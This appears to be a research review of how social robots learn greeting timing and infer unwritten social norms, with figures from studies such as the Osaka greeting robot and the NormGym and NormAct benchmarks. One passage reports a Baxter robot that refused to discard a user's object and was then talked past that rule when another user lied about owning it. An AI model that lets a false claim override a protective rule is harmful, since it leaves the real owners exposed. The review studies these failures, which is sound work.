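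The new system waved in 96% of the scenes where the volunteers wanted a wave, compared with 69% for the original. But it waited in only 86% of the scenes where they wanted it to wait, whereas the original waited in all of them.

The robot's low score in live trials is hard to explain. Its prediction network got all three events right in 88.9% of the recorded scenes. At that accuracy, the robot should have earned more than 500 points in 600 live steps, but it earned 66, compared with 17 for random choice. Under the stated rule, a score of 66 means that all three predictions were right in at most 19% of the steps. The researchers attribute the low score to people who stopped responding when the robot repeated itself, but the robot should still have earned points if it predicted that they wouldn't respond.

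### What the robot learned and what it didn't

The robot learned when someone was likely to take its hand. It waited when a person was working on a laptop or had their hands full, and when a group was walking away. It waved to someone coming down the stairs towards it. The researchers conclude that it had learned to infer people's intentions. The reward supports only a narrower conclusion, that the networks had learned which scenes tend to come before a touch on the glove.

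The robot had no information about why people refused a handshake. It received the same 0.1 penalty whether they were carrying a tray or disliked robots. It also couldn't learn whether people minded being greeted. A wave that interrupted a conversation brought no penalty, and a handshake accepted out of embarrassment brought the same reward as a friendly one. The researchers report no interviews with the people it greeted, and they left the effect of the other three actions on people for future work. The robot also couldn't discover a greeting that its designers had left out, such as a bow, even if people in the cafeteria would have preferred it.

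A companion study shows that the volunteers' votes are a poor substitute for the reactions of the people present. *Show, Attend and Interact* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) used the same 14 days of data to train a network that concentrates on part of the picture. The robot turned its head and body towards that part, so that people could see whom it was addressing. Volunteers approved 90.5% of its decisions, almost the same as for the first system, but people in public accepted 74% of its handshakes, up from 48%. The volunteers could not see the difference that mattered to the people in the room because they saw only a short clip and the name of an action.

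Even this version offered its hand again to people who had just shaken it. It had no record of whom it had already greeted, so it treated a person who stayed in front of it as a new chance to shake hands. Adding a memory might solve this, but the case also shows that a robot can learn when a greeting works without learning that one greeting is enough.

### How much practice a robot needs

The Osaka result comes from one robot and one period of training. In *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals*, Belo, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) report an attempt to repeat the procedure in a simulator. Learning was unstable, and the robot's total reward never settled over 14 rounds of about 2,000 steps. The simulated people followed scripts and probability tables, so this doesn't prove that the original training was also unstable, but it makes a second run with real people more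 desirable.

Belo and colleagues switched to 15,000 short episodes of up to 25 steps each. At Pepper's average pace in Osaka, that many steps could take more than a year at four hours a day. They also gave the simulated robot information about the person's facial expression. Thirteen people then judged its decisions in 100 scenes. The published accuracy is 89.5%, counted in the same generous way as the Osaka figure. The detailed results imply that a majority of the judges approved 79 of the 100 decisions, compared with 45 for a version without facial expressions and 24 for random choices.

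The robot's reward included a small penalty for a wave that nobody noticed, but no bonus for a successful one. With a bonus, the robot might have collected reward by waving at the same person over and over.

Random exploration may also be unnecessary in small tasks. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), people trained a robot that either always took its highest-rated action or sometimes chose at random (an epsilon-greedy policy). The average reward in the last eight trials did not differ significantly between the two policies.

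### Learning live in a shopping mall

A more recent experiment used a method that wastes fewer trials. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a 28-centimetre robot called Sota next to the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted with people, in over 1,400 encounters. Before each encounter, it chose one of six ways of speaking, each combining a slow, normal or fast voice with concise or detailed answers.

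The robot chose its greeting style by Thompson sampling. For each style, it kept a probability distribution over the success rate, which was wide at first and narrowed with experience. Before each encounter, it drew one random number from each distribution and used the style with the highest number. A style with few trials sometimes produced a high number and got another chance, but one that had failed repeatedly seldom did.

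Song and colleagues ran the experiment with three definitions of success. The first was a satisfaction rating from visitors. Researchers watching by camera judged the other two: whether the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks, and whether it lasted at least two exchanges.

| Definition of success | Style with the highest success rate | Style used most often |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, concise (63.3%) | Normal, detailed |
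| Goodbye or thanks | Normal, concise (39.2%) | Normal, concise |
| At least two exchanges | Fast, detailed (59.8%) | Slow, concise |

The robot quickly abandoned failing styles. When a goodbye or thanks counted as success, the slow detailed and fast detailed styles each failed all five of their compulsory first trials. In the next 450 encounters, the robot used the slow detailed style only four more times and the fast detailed style only three, all unsuccessfully. At the Osaka experiment's average exploration rate, it would have used each about 58 times.

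The fast detailed style also worked best for keeping people talking. A visitor who is still asking questions hasn't said goodbye, so whether this style counts as a success depends on what the designers want. The designers in Osaka wanted handshakes, and the robot might have learned to behave differently if they had chosen another aim.

The mall study doesn't show how much better the robot did by learning than it would have done with a fixed style or a random choice of styles. The researchers collected data with random styles, but they considered the comparison unfair because most of that data came from holidays, when the visitors were different.

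### Keeping the trials harmless

A robot can also spare people by experimenting only with behaviour that is acceptable in any case. Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues did this in *When to Say "Hi"* (2025), with a robot head at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. Visitors who wanted to talk to it first pressed a buzzer to agree to being recorded. The robot then chose at random whether to greet them or to listen for their greeting. In the 201 one-person visits that the researchers used, the visitor opened the conversation 59% of the time.

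The researchers labelled the recordings themselves, marking at each moment whether the robot should wait, speak or listen. They trained a model on these labels, so this was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In 22 visits kept for testing, the model was right 73.6% of the time, while a model that always answered "wait" would have been right 45% of the time. The trained model had most trouble recognising when to listen, because often the only sign that a visitor is about to speak is a slight movement of the mouth.

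Because of the buzzer, everyone in the Bonn data had already chosen to talk to the robot. The model therefore could not learn the hardest part of the Osaka problem, which was recognising people who would rather be left alone.

### Finding out whether people mind

Measuring displeasure would require a better signal than a touch on a glove, and people's spontaneous reactions are an obvious candidate. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how clear these reactions are outside the laboratory. For three weeks, a robot arm sold coffee in a university hallway and sometimes made deliberate mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. The researchers analysed 39 visits by 49 people, during which the robot made 43 errors.

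People reacted to errors in many ways, but they reacted in much the same ways when nothing had gone wrong. Someone laughed at 35% of the errors, and in 33% of the visits someone laughed for a reason unrelated to an error. People also reacted to their phones and to one another, especially in groups. A robot that treated every laugh as feedback on its behaviour would therefore learn many false lessons.

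Researchers could also ask people directly how they perceived the robot's behavior, but they seldom do. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a 2021 survey of studies with physical robots and real people, several studies report only how the learning progressed, not how people perceived the result. Most robots had few actions, one task and one reward. Researchers paid little attention to safety limits, apparently because they were usually in the laboratory and could step in.

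Little had changed five years later. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real people's feedback and researchers measured the effects on both the robots and the people. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Only one measured trust, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

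Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment in which participants gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. One group gave feedback when the system asked, and the other gave it whenever they chose. The unprompted feedback more closely matched participants' later answers about feeling safe. A robot that asks for a rating after every greeting could therefore still miss the moment when someone felt uneasy.

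## Working out a rule from how people behave and react

A care robot can measure a rug, drive onto it and check whether its wheels slip, but these tests won't show whether the residents would mind a robot on it. The robot can learn what is permitted only from people. Since people rarely state their rules, it has to infer them from evidence that usually fits more than one rule.

### What counts as evidence

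The most direct evidence of a rule is a sanction for something the robot has just done. If someone shouts as the robot crosses the rug, it has probably broken a rule, but the rule could be about the rug, about speed or about blocking the television.

A robot can also learn a rule when someone else is rebuked. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that an important effect of a sanction is to signal what is normative to everyone who sees or hears about it, for example through gossip. A robot that overhears a rebuke learns without offending anyone, but it can't be sure that the rule applies to robots, because some rules apply only to people in certain roles. For example, a nurse may scold a visitor for entering the medicine room even though nurses are allowed in.

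Compliance is much easier to observe than sanctions, because people mostly follow their own rules, but it is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues describe it as narrowing the set of candidate norms, whereas a sanction directly marks an act as impermissible. For example, residents who walk round the rug may be following a rule or just taking the shortest way to the door.

Spoken instructions are clearer than behavior or reactions, but speakers leave things out. Someone who says "Keep off the rug" may mean only until it dries. If the robot asks a question, the answer covers only what the robot asked about and may reflect one resident's taste rather than a shared norm.

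Olson and Forbus add stories to this list, such as one in which a girl's mother is upset with her for doing something. They also propose recording how common a behaviour is separately from whether people approve of it. A robot can then represent a behaviour that is common but unwelcome, such as talking during a film.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such evidence. To compare a candidate rule with the possibility that there is no rule, the robot can use it in this form:

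new odds = old odds × P(evidence | rule) ÷ P(evidence | no rule)

P(evidence | rule) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rule exists. Dividing it by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the rule doesn't exist gives the likelihood ratio. The table shows invented values for a rule against crossing the rug.

| What the robot observes | Probability with the rule | Probability without it | Odds multiplied by |
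|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses the rug and gets a rebuke | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| It crosses and gets no rebuke | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A resident walks round the rug | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| A resident walks across it | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Ten residents in a row walk round it | 0.60 | 0.006 | 99 |

Suppose the robot starts by giving the rule a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. From there, one rebuke raises the probability to 64%, and ten avoidances raise it to 92%. About six avoidances have the same effect as one rebuke. The robot can therefore learn more by watching people than by provoking them, and watching doesn't upset anyone.

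This result assumes that the ten observations are independent. If ten residents follow a nurse round the rug in single file, the robot has observed one choice of route, and the probability rises only to about 15%. The result also assumes that the robot's model of behaviour is right. If the rug lies in a corner that people would avoid 90% of the time anyway, ten avoidances multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 99.

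The starting probability matters too. If the robot had started the rule at 1% instead of 10%, ten avoidances would have left it at 50%. Olson and Forbus ask how anyone would obtain such starting values for human attitudes. They prefer Dempster–Shafer theory, which needs no starting probabilities and can leave some belief uncommitted when a source is unreliable.

A robot can't learn some rules by watching residents go about their day. If residents often walk across a rug, a general ban on crossing it is unlikely, but they may still object to a robot's wheels on it. They would walk across it whether or not there was a rule for robots, so watching them walk gives no evidence about whether such a rule exists. The robot would have to cross the rug and see what happens, ask someone, or see how people react when another robot crosses it.

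Researchers have used this approach with software agents for some time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several versions, including a method by Cranefield and colleagues that treats each possible norm as a hypothesis and tests it using Bayesian inference. A robot among people may also be unsure about facts a rule depends on, such as who owns an object.

### Learning who owns what

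Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, deal with both kinds of uncertainty. They begin with a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker is telling the robot that Casey owns the mug and ordering it to leave the mug alone. The speaker also implies a general rule, that the robot should leave the mug alone because Casey owns it.

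Their system stored rules in a simple logical form, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone", and treated everything else as allowed. It also stored a probability that each person owned each object. If the probability that someone owned a wallet was 75%, the probability that throwing it away was forbidden was also 75%, and the system followed the rule if that figure exceeded a threshold set by the user.

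When someone forbade an action on an object, the system began with a rule against that action on any object. It then added conditions, such as "if it is red" or "if Casey owns it", looking for a version that still covered the forbidden object but as few permitted ones as possible. When someone allowed an action that its rules forbade, it added an exception to the rule.

People could also state a rule directly. The system then treated the rule as possibly too broad but not too narrow. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only the things they are using at the time, but they almost never mean that the robot should leave everyone's things alone.

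A ban could also reveal an owner. The system calculated

P(A owns it | ban) = P(ban | A owns it) × P(A owns it) ÷ P(ban)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that Alexis owns a box and, independently, a 20% chance that Blake does. Its only relevant rule is not to throw away things that people own. There is a 52% chance that at least one of them owns the box, and therefore that the rule forbids throwing it away. If someone then stops the robot from throwing the box away, the probability of ownership rises to 77% for Alexis and 38% for Blake. These add up to more than 100% because Alexis and Blake may own the box together.

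A surprising ban can mean either that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. The system used a rough test to decide which. If more than 10% of the permissions it had received conflicted with its rules, it looked for new rules. Otherwise it kept the rules and changed its beliefs about ownership.

Tan and colleagues measured this in simulation, with 20 coloured blocks and three owners. The system had to learn not to throw away any owned block, not to pick up one person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The table shows the average percentage of permissions that the learned rules got right over 100 trials. Treating everything as allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

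| Share of the permissions revealed | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The lower rows are the better test, because a robot that has heard every permission has nothing left to predict. When the data were sparse or uncertain, the learned rules predicted most permissions correctly but often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. A robot following them could behave well in a familiar room but break the real rule somewhere else. Because the rules were explicit, a user could read them and supply the right one.

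In another test, the system had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per task, counting both forbidden actions and needless refusals. If it had assumed everything was allowed, it would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The corrections were always accurate, which a robot couldn't expect from people.

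The evidence from a physical robot is a video demonstration without measurements. A two-armed robot called Baxter was clearing a table when a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It stopped and left the other red objects alone because it predicted, correctly, that they belonged to the same person. When a second user told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. The second user then falsely claimed to be the sole owner, and the robot threw the object away. Users could therefore get round the learned ownership rule by lying.

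### Asking about the rules of a place

Tan and colleagues' robot learned mostly from being corrected. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a Pepper robot ask questions instead. They drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State campus. At each place, it turned its head to film its surroundings and either named the type of place or said the type was new. The experimenter then typed the correct label. The robot was right at four of the five places of a new type and four of the five of a type it had already seen.

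Pepper could then ask up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk. Ayub and Wagner set this limit to avoid annoying people, and three questions took about ten seconds. Pepper chose the questions at random. Asking about whatever it was least sure of might work better, since a yes-or-no question provides the most information when both answers are equally likely.

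The robot, Pepper, recorded its beliefs as Dempster–Shafer intervals. The lower number shows how strongly the evidence supports a permission, and the upper number shows how plausible the permission remains given the evidence. After one "yes" the interval was 1 to 1, and after one "no" it was 0 to 0, so Pepper treated a single answer as certain. Pepper was told that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, and the interval for libraries then became 0 to 0.5.

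That interval shows the answers conflicted, but it doesn't show why. The two libraries may have had different rules, or one answer may have been a mistake. If the rules did differ, Pepper would have done better to store them separately than to combine them into one uncertain rule for all libraries. The experiment can't settle this, because the experimenter gave all the answers, based on earlier studies of norms, and the method treated those answers as correct. Pepper also never had to act on what it had learned.

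A robot that learns rules by asking may break one before it can ask about it. Pepper learned that it was not allowed to capture images in a bathroom, but it had to film each bathroom to recognise it before it could ask. A robot therefore needs some rules before it starts learning, and a rule about cameras in bathrooms is an obvious one to program in advance.

### People who instruct and evaluate

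People mix teaching methods when they are free to choose. In the experiment in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. Before each action, they could either tell the robot what to do or evaluate what it proposed to do. Of these teachers, 89.5% used both methods, switching between them depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that changes in people's trust in the robot also affected their choice.

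How a person chooses to teach a robot can itself be informative. If people tend to give instructions after a poor performance, then an instruction suggests that the robot's last action was bad, even if nobody criticised it. A robot that interprets each instruction without considering its previous action would miss this.

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) at Brown University describe an agent that learns from both instructions and scores. They tested it in a grid world of 50 cells in five colours. The agent had to reach a cell of the goal colour while avoiding prohibited colours, and it had to learn each colour's value from its teacher. When the teacher recommended a move, the agent adjusted these values to make that move more likely. A positive score made the move it had just taken more likely, and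 a negative score made it less likely. Because the values were assigned to colours rather than individual cells, one correction affected every cell of the same colour.

The teachers were programs. One type scored each move by its long-term consequences, given how the agent currently behaved. Agents that gave a lot of weight to future rewards reached the goal but broke many rules, while those that gave them little weight broke few rules but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents treating each score as a rating of their last move, when the teacher was scoring where their behaviour would lead.

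The same thing could easily happen in a care home. A robot cuts across the rug to bring a resident her glasses, and she says "Well done," meaning the glasses. If the robot applies the praise to its last few movements, it learns that crossing the rug is welcome.

A different scoring method avoided the problem. The teacher judged only the latest move, with an extra penalty for breaking a rule, and assumed that the agent would behave perfectly from then on. Far-sighted agents then reached the goal and broke few rules. When the researchers mixed this scoring with instructions, agents broke fewer rules as the share of instructions rose, but reached the goal less often. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% scores seemed the best compromise, although the differences were modest. The programs chose between instructions and scores at random, whereas people choose for reasons, so real teachers might do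 better or worse.

Feedback can also apply to more than one move. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could tell it which rooms were acceptable, instead of correcting its path through each room.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, make a related distinction between instructions, which tell an agent what to do, and descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. They found that instructions are better when the agent has little autonomy and descriptions are better when it has more. "Go behind the chairs" is enough for a robot that makes one trip under supervision. A robot that plans its own routes all week would probably learn more from "People hate it when you block the screen", because it can apply that to routes nobody has mentioned.

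Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that different kinds of feedback may complement one another, but each may also have its own bias. Combining several kinds therefore doesn't automatically improve learning.

### Faces and actions

People also reveal what they think without meaning to teach. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) tested whether a program could use these signals to predict people's preferences. In a study first published in 2023, 194 people played two rounds of the video game Space Invaders online while a webcam recorded their faces. A computer-controlled partner came to help them early in one round and late in the other. Afterwards, the players said which partner they preferred, if either.

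The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Guessing scored at most about 0.33. The best type of model overall scored 0.50 using only the players' questionnaire answers, 0.56 with facial movements, head position and gaze added, and 0.60 with data about the game as well. Adding the nonverbal signals also improved two other types of model, but a fourth dropped from 0.50 to 0.47.

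These gains are small and may partly be luck, because Candon reports the best result from many variants of each model, and there were far more variants with nonverbal data than without. The most useful information still came from questionnaire answers that a robot in a lounge doesn't have, especially whether people liked the partner's behaviour and whether they found it annoying.

Reactions may also fade. In another of Candon's datasets, 40 people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes and changed its pose before each of six pictures. Their faces became slightly less expressive over the session, although they tended to grow more expressive just before each picture. If residents react less as they get used to a robot, a lack of protest becomes weaker evidence that they approve. In the rug example, suppose the chance of a rebuke after a violation falls from 80% to 30%. One crossing without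 a rebuke then multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.74 instead of 0.21. A robot that still used 0.21 would conclude far too quickly that nobody minded.

Candon also used people's actions as evidence. A robot passed ingredients to a person, who assembled pizzas and could press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot did. The robot also learned from the person's choices. For example, if someone put cheese on first, the robot inferred that it should pass the cheese first.

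In simulation, combining buttons and actions gave an average error of 0.15 in the estimated preferences, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. With 21 real people, the errors were much larger: 0.85 for both, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions. The differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon calculated that the robot would act against the person's wishes slightly less often with actions alone (33%) than with both (36%), and most often with buttons alone (47%).

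The pizza robot was learning one person's preferences, which are not yet a norm. A resident who frowns at a robot on the rug may be enforcing a rule of the home or may simply dislike robots. To tell the difference, the robot would need to see whether other people react the same way, including when the resident isn't there.

### Learning rules by watching a group

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built software agents that learn norms from a whole group. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests while obeying a shared set of norms, so it can infer a norm when several of them pass up something they would be expected to want.

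To predict what the other agents will do, the learner uses the same softmax formula that an exploring robot can use to choose its own actions. In an invented example, an agent can either pick an apple or walk past it. Walking past is worth 0, and picking the apple is worth its normal value, minus 3 if there is a norm against it. With a temperature of 1, the formula gives these probabilities.

| Value of the apple | Chance of walking past without the norm | Chance of walking past with it | Odds of the norm multiplied by |
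|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 27% | 88% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 6.1 |

The more tempting the apple, the more the learner can infer from someone leaving it alone. In the care home, a robot would learn more about whether an armchair is off limits if tired residents stayed standing beside it than if they passed it on their way to lunch.

In the experiment, agents collected apples around a river that had to stay clean for the apples to grow back. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and there were no sanctions. Some norms were prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and others were obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched the agents for 300 steps and calculated the probability of each of 68 possible norms.

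After 300 steps, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms on average, or about four of the five, counting only those to which it gave a probability of at least 95%. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that some reinforcement learners need. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer believed in were real, because it had also added roughly nine that didn't exist. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, only 6% of the norms it believed in were real.

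Some of the false norms came from coincidences. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". Other errors arose because the newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately to save computation. If agents cleaned the river whenever it was more than 30% dirty, they also cleaned it whenever it was more than 40% dirty, so the newcomer could believe in both rules. If it had evaluated the norms together, it could have recognised that the first explained the evidence for the second.

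The newcomer also overlooked a real norm. A farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but had to chase the cleaner to deliver them and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 40% on average, because it took the failures as evidence that there was no such duty. A robot could make the same mistake in a home where everyone is supposed to visit a bedridden resident but few find the time.

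False norms can spread when learners watch one another. In a further test, three agents started without any norms, tried out possible ones and learned from each other's behaviour. They came to agree on a shared set of norms, but many were silly rules. When one agent obeys a rule on a hunch, the others have a reason to believe in the rule, and their obedience then seems to confirm the hunch. Updating by Bayes' rule overstates the evidence because the observations aren't independent.

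### Rules that are not on the list

All these systems chose from possibilities that their designers had supplied. Oldenburg and Tan listed 68 norms. Tan and colleagues' robot could combine conditions into new rules, but the conditions came from a fixed vocabulary that included ownership, colour and location. Pepper could ask about six actions, and Hsiung and colleagues' agent could assign values to five colours. Candon's pizza robot started with a list of the eight task features that might matter.

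If a rule isn't on the robot's list of possibilities, its probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it. More evidence can even make the robot surer of a wrong answer. Suppose the residents' rule is to walk round the rug while one of them is asleep in the chair next to it, and she is asleep half the time. They avoid the rug 95% of the time when she is asleep and 60% of the time when she is awake, or 77.5% overall. The robot compares only two possibilities, a permanent ban and no rule. Each avoidance multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.58, and each crossing divides them by 8. After 50 passes, the odds of a ban have typically shrunk by a factor of about 270. The robot is now almost certain that there is no rule, so it drives across the rug while she sleeps.

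A designer could add "while someone is asleep" to the list, but a longer list makes it more likely that the robot will mistake a coincidence for a rule, as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer did. Residents would therefore need a way to check which rules the robot had adopted.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest using a language model to estimate how plausible each rule is before the robot starts watching. Candidate rules could then be ordinary sentences instead of combinations of a few fixed terms. But a language model would probably favour rules that are common in its training text, which are unlikely to include a home's customs about a particular rug. Li and colleagues generated norms unique to their simulated communities, partly to make it harder for an agent to succeed by recalling familiar ones.

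## How well AI agents learn unwritten rules

Language models could suggest rules to robots, and they increasingly plan what robots do. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes one such model as a "high-level brain" that lets a robot talk with people and plan tasks in several steps, while a separate model controls the motors. Robots that sort parts in two Mercedes-Benz factories divide the work similarly, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). In a care home, the planning model would decide whether the robot waits its turn for the lift.

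Language models predict ordinary manners well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, and asked language models to predict the average ratings. GPT-5's predictions were closer to the averages than the ratings of 97.8% of the participants, and GPT-4.5's were closer than those of all 555. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinions and were not trying to guess the average. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as predicting 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

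AI agents that know a norm don't always follow it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro plan the actions of a simulated robot in 550 everyday scenes. The robot could reach each goal either politely or rudely, for example by waiting in a queue or cutting in. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. Stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%.

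Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, while a written description of the relevant objects and people raised it to 67.1%. The planner apparently had the norms already but failed to detect when one applied. The descriptions may have helped partly because the people who wrote them had already selected the relevant details.

A care home also has rules that no training text mentions, such as which armchair belongs to whom. To follow them, a robot needs normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a community enforces and to adjust to them. It has to detect a sanction, connect it with the behaviour that caused it and change what it does next. Two teams tested this ability in 2026 with invented norms that a model couldn't have memorised. Li and colleagues used a grid world called NormGym, and Wynn and colleagues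 used text debates. Neither study involved a robot or a real community.

### The NormGym test

In NormGym, a newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café or a library, where five to nine other agents pursue their own goals. The newcomer must reach a spot such as the counter or a seat, then leave through a door. At each step it can move one cell or wait. When any agent breaks the hidden norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The forbidden move still works, so an agent can leave through the wrong door and complete its task.

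Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

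The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then completes six test episodes per norm, or 300 in total, half in the café and half in an unfamiliar layout. During the tests, it uses its last stated belief and can't revise it.

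In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent cannot comply by accident. Because an agent could still avoid violations by standing still, the main measure, joint success, requires it to reach both goals without any violations.

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
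| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3% in the café. Opus 5, the strongest model, reached 95.7% of its goals there, so the tasks themselves were easy for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm. The gain was largest for queues, where its joint success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

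Each model had only one attempt at learning each norm. With 50 attempts per model, Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 48.5% against Opus 5's 30.3%.

The human figure uses the best person's result on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person either masters a norm completely or fails, and succeeds 41% of the time, then at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The researchers intended the figure to show that people can solve the tests, and it does, but a typical person may have done no better than Opus 5.

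### Trial and error without a language model

Li and colleagues also tried learning from reward alone. For each norm, they trained two deep Q-networks from scratch, the same kind of algorithm the greeting robot in Osaka used. One network had a simple design, and the other processed the map with image filters. Each practised for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as the language models had.

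Their joint success in the café was 8.0% for the simple network and 12.7% for the other. Both scored 2.0% in new layouts.

The networks waited on about 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they only waited. The rewards help to explain this. A network gained 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. If an attempt to reach a goal carries more than a 50% risk of a violation, trying loses reward on average. A high penalty had made the Osaka robot similarly reluctant to act.

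Without the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached 100% and 98.3% of their goals in the café, but joint success was only 6.7% and 8.7%. Keeping the penalties and adding a reward for each step towards the goal made the networks move more, and they reached 39.0% and 54.7% of their goals, but joint success stayed below 9%. Excessive caution was only part of the problem, because even when the networks moved, they mostly hadn't learned to reach both goals without breaking the norm.

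### Learning mostly from one's own violations

To see how the language models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how closely each stated belief matched the real norm, from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked a sample of 300 scores and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

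Models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. People who took the test said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. By step 96, it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without receiving a red X, the penalty for breaking a rule. It gave up the belief only after receiving a red X itself. NormGym penalizes every violation, so a single unpenalized move was enough to refute the rule. Even if only one violation in ten were penalized, the probability of 173 unpenalized violations in a row would be about 1 in 80 million.

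The design of the test may partly explain this pattern. The written prompt pointed out the newcomer's own sanctions, and the memory of recent steps also recorded them. Other agents' sanctions appeared as a red X in a picture for only one step, so a model that reads text better than pictures would have had more trouble learning from others. People also had to watch for the red X, but they may be better at spotting it.

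This weakness would be a problem for a care robot. If the robot learned nothing from watching residents walk round the rug, it would have to cross the rug and annoy someone to discover the rule.

The models also came to believe in rules that didn't exist. The researchers split each final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added spurious rules about an exit route and several areas to keep out of. An invented rule lowers joint success only when it leads to a violation or keeps the agent from its goals, so a robot could score well and still take pointless detours.

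### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tested whether training could improve this ability. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose a permitted action and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its joint success in the café rose from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes).

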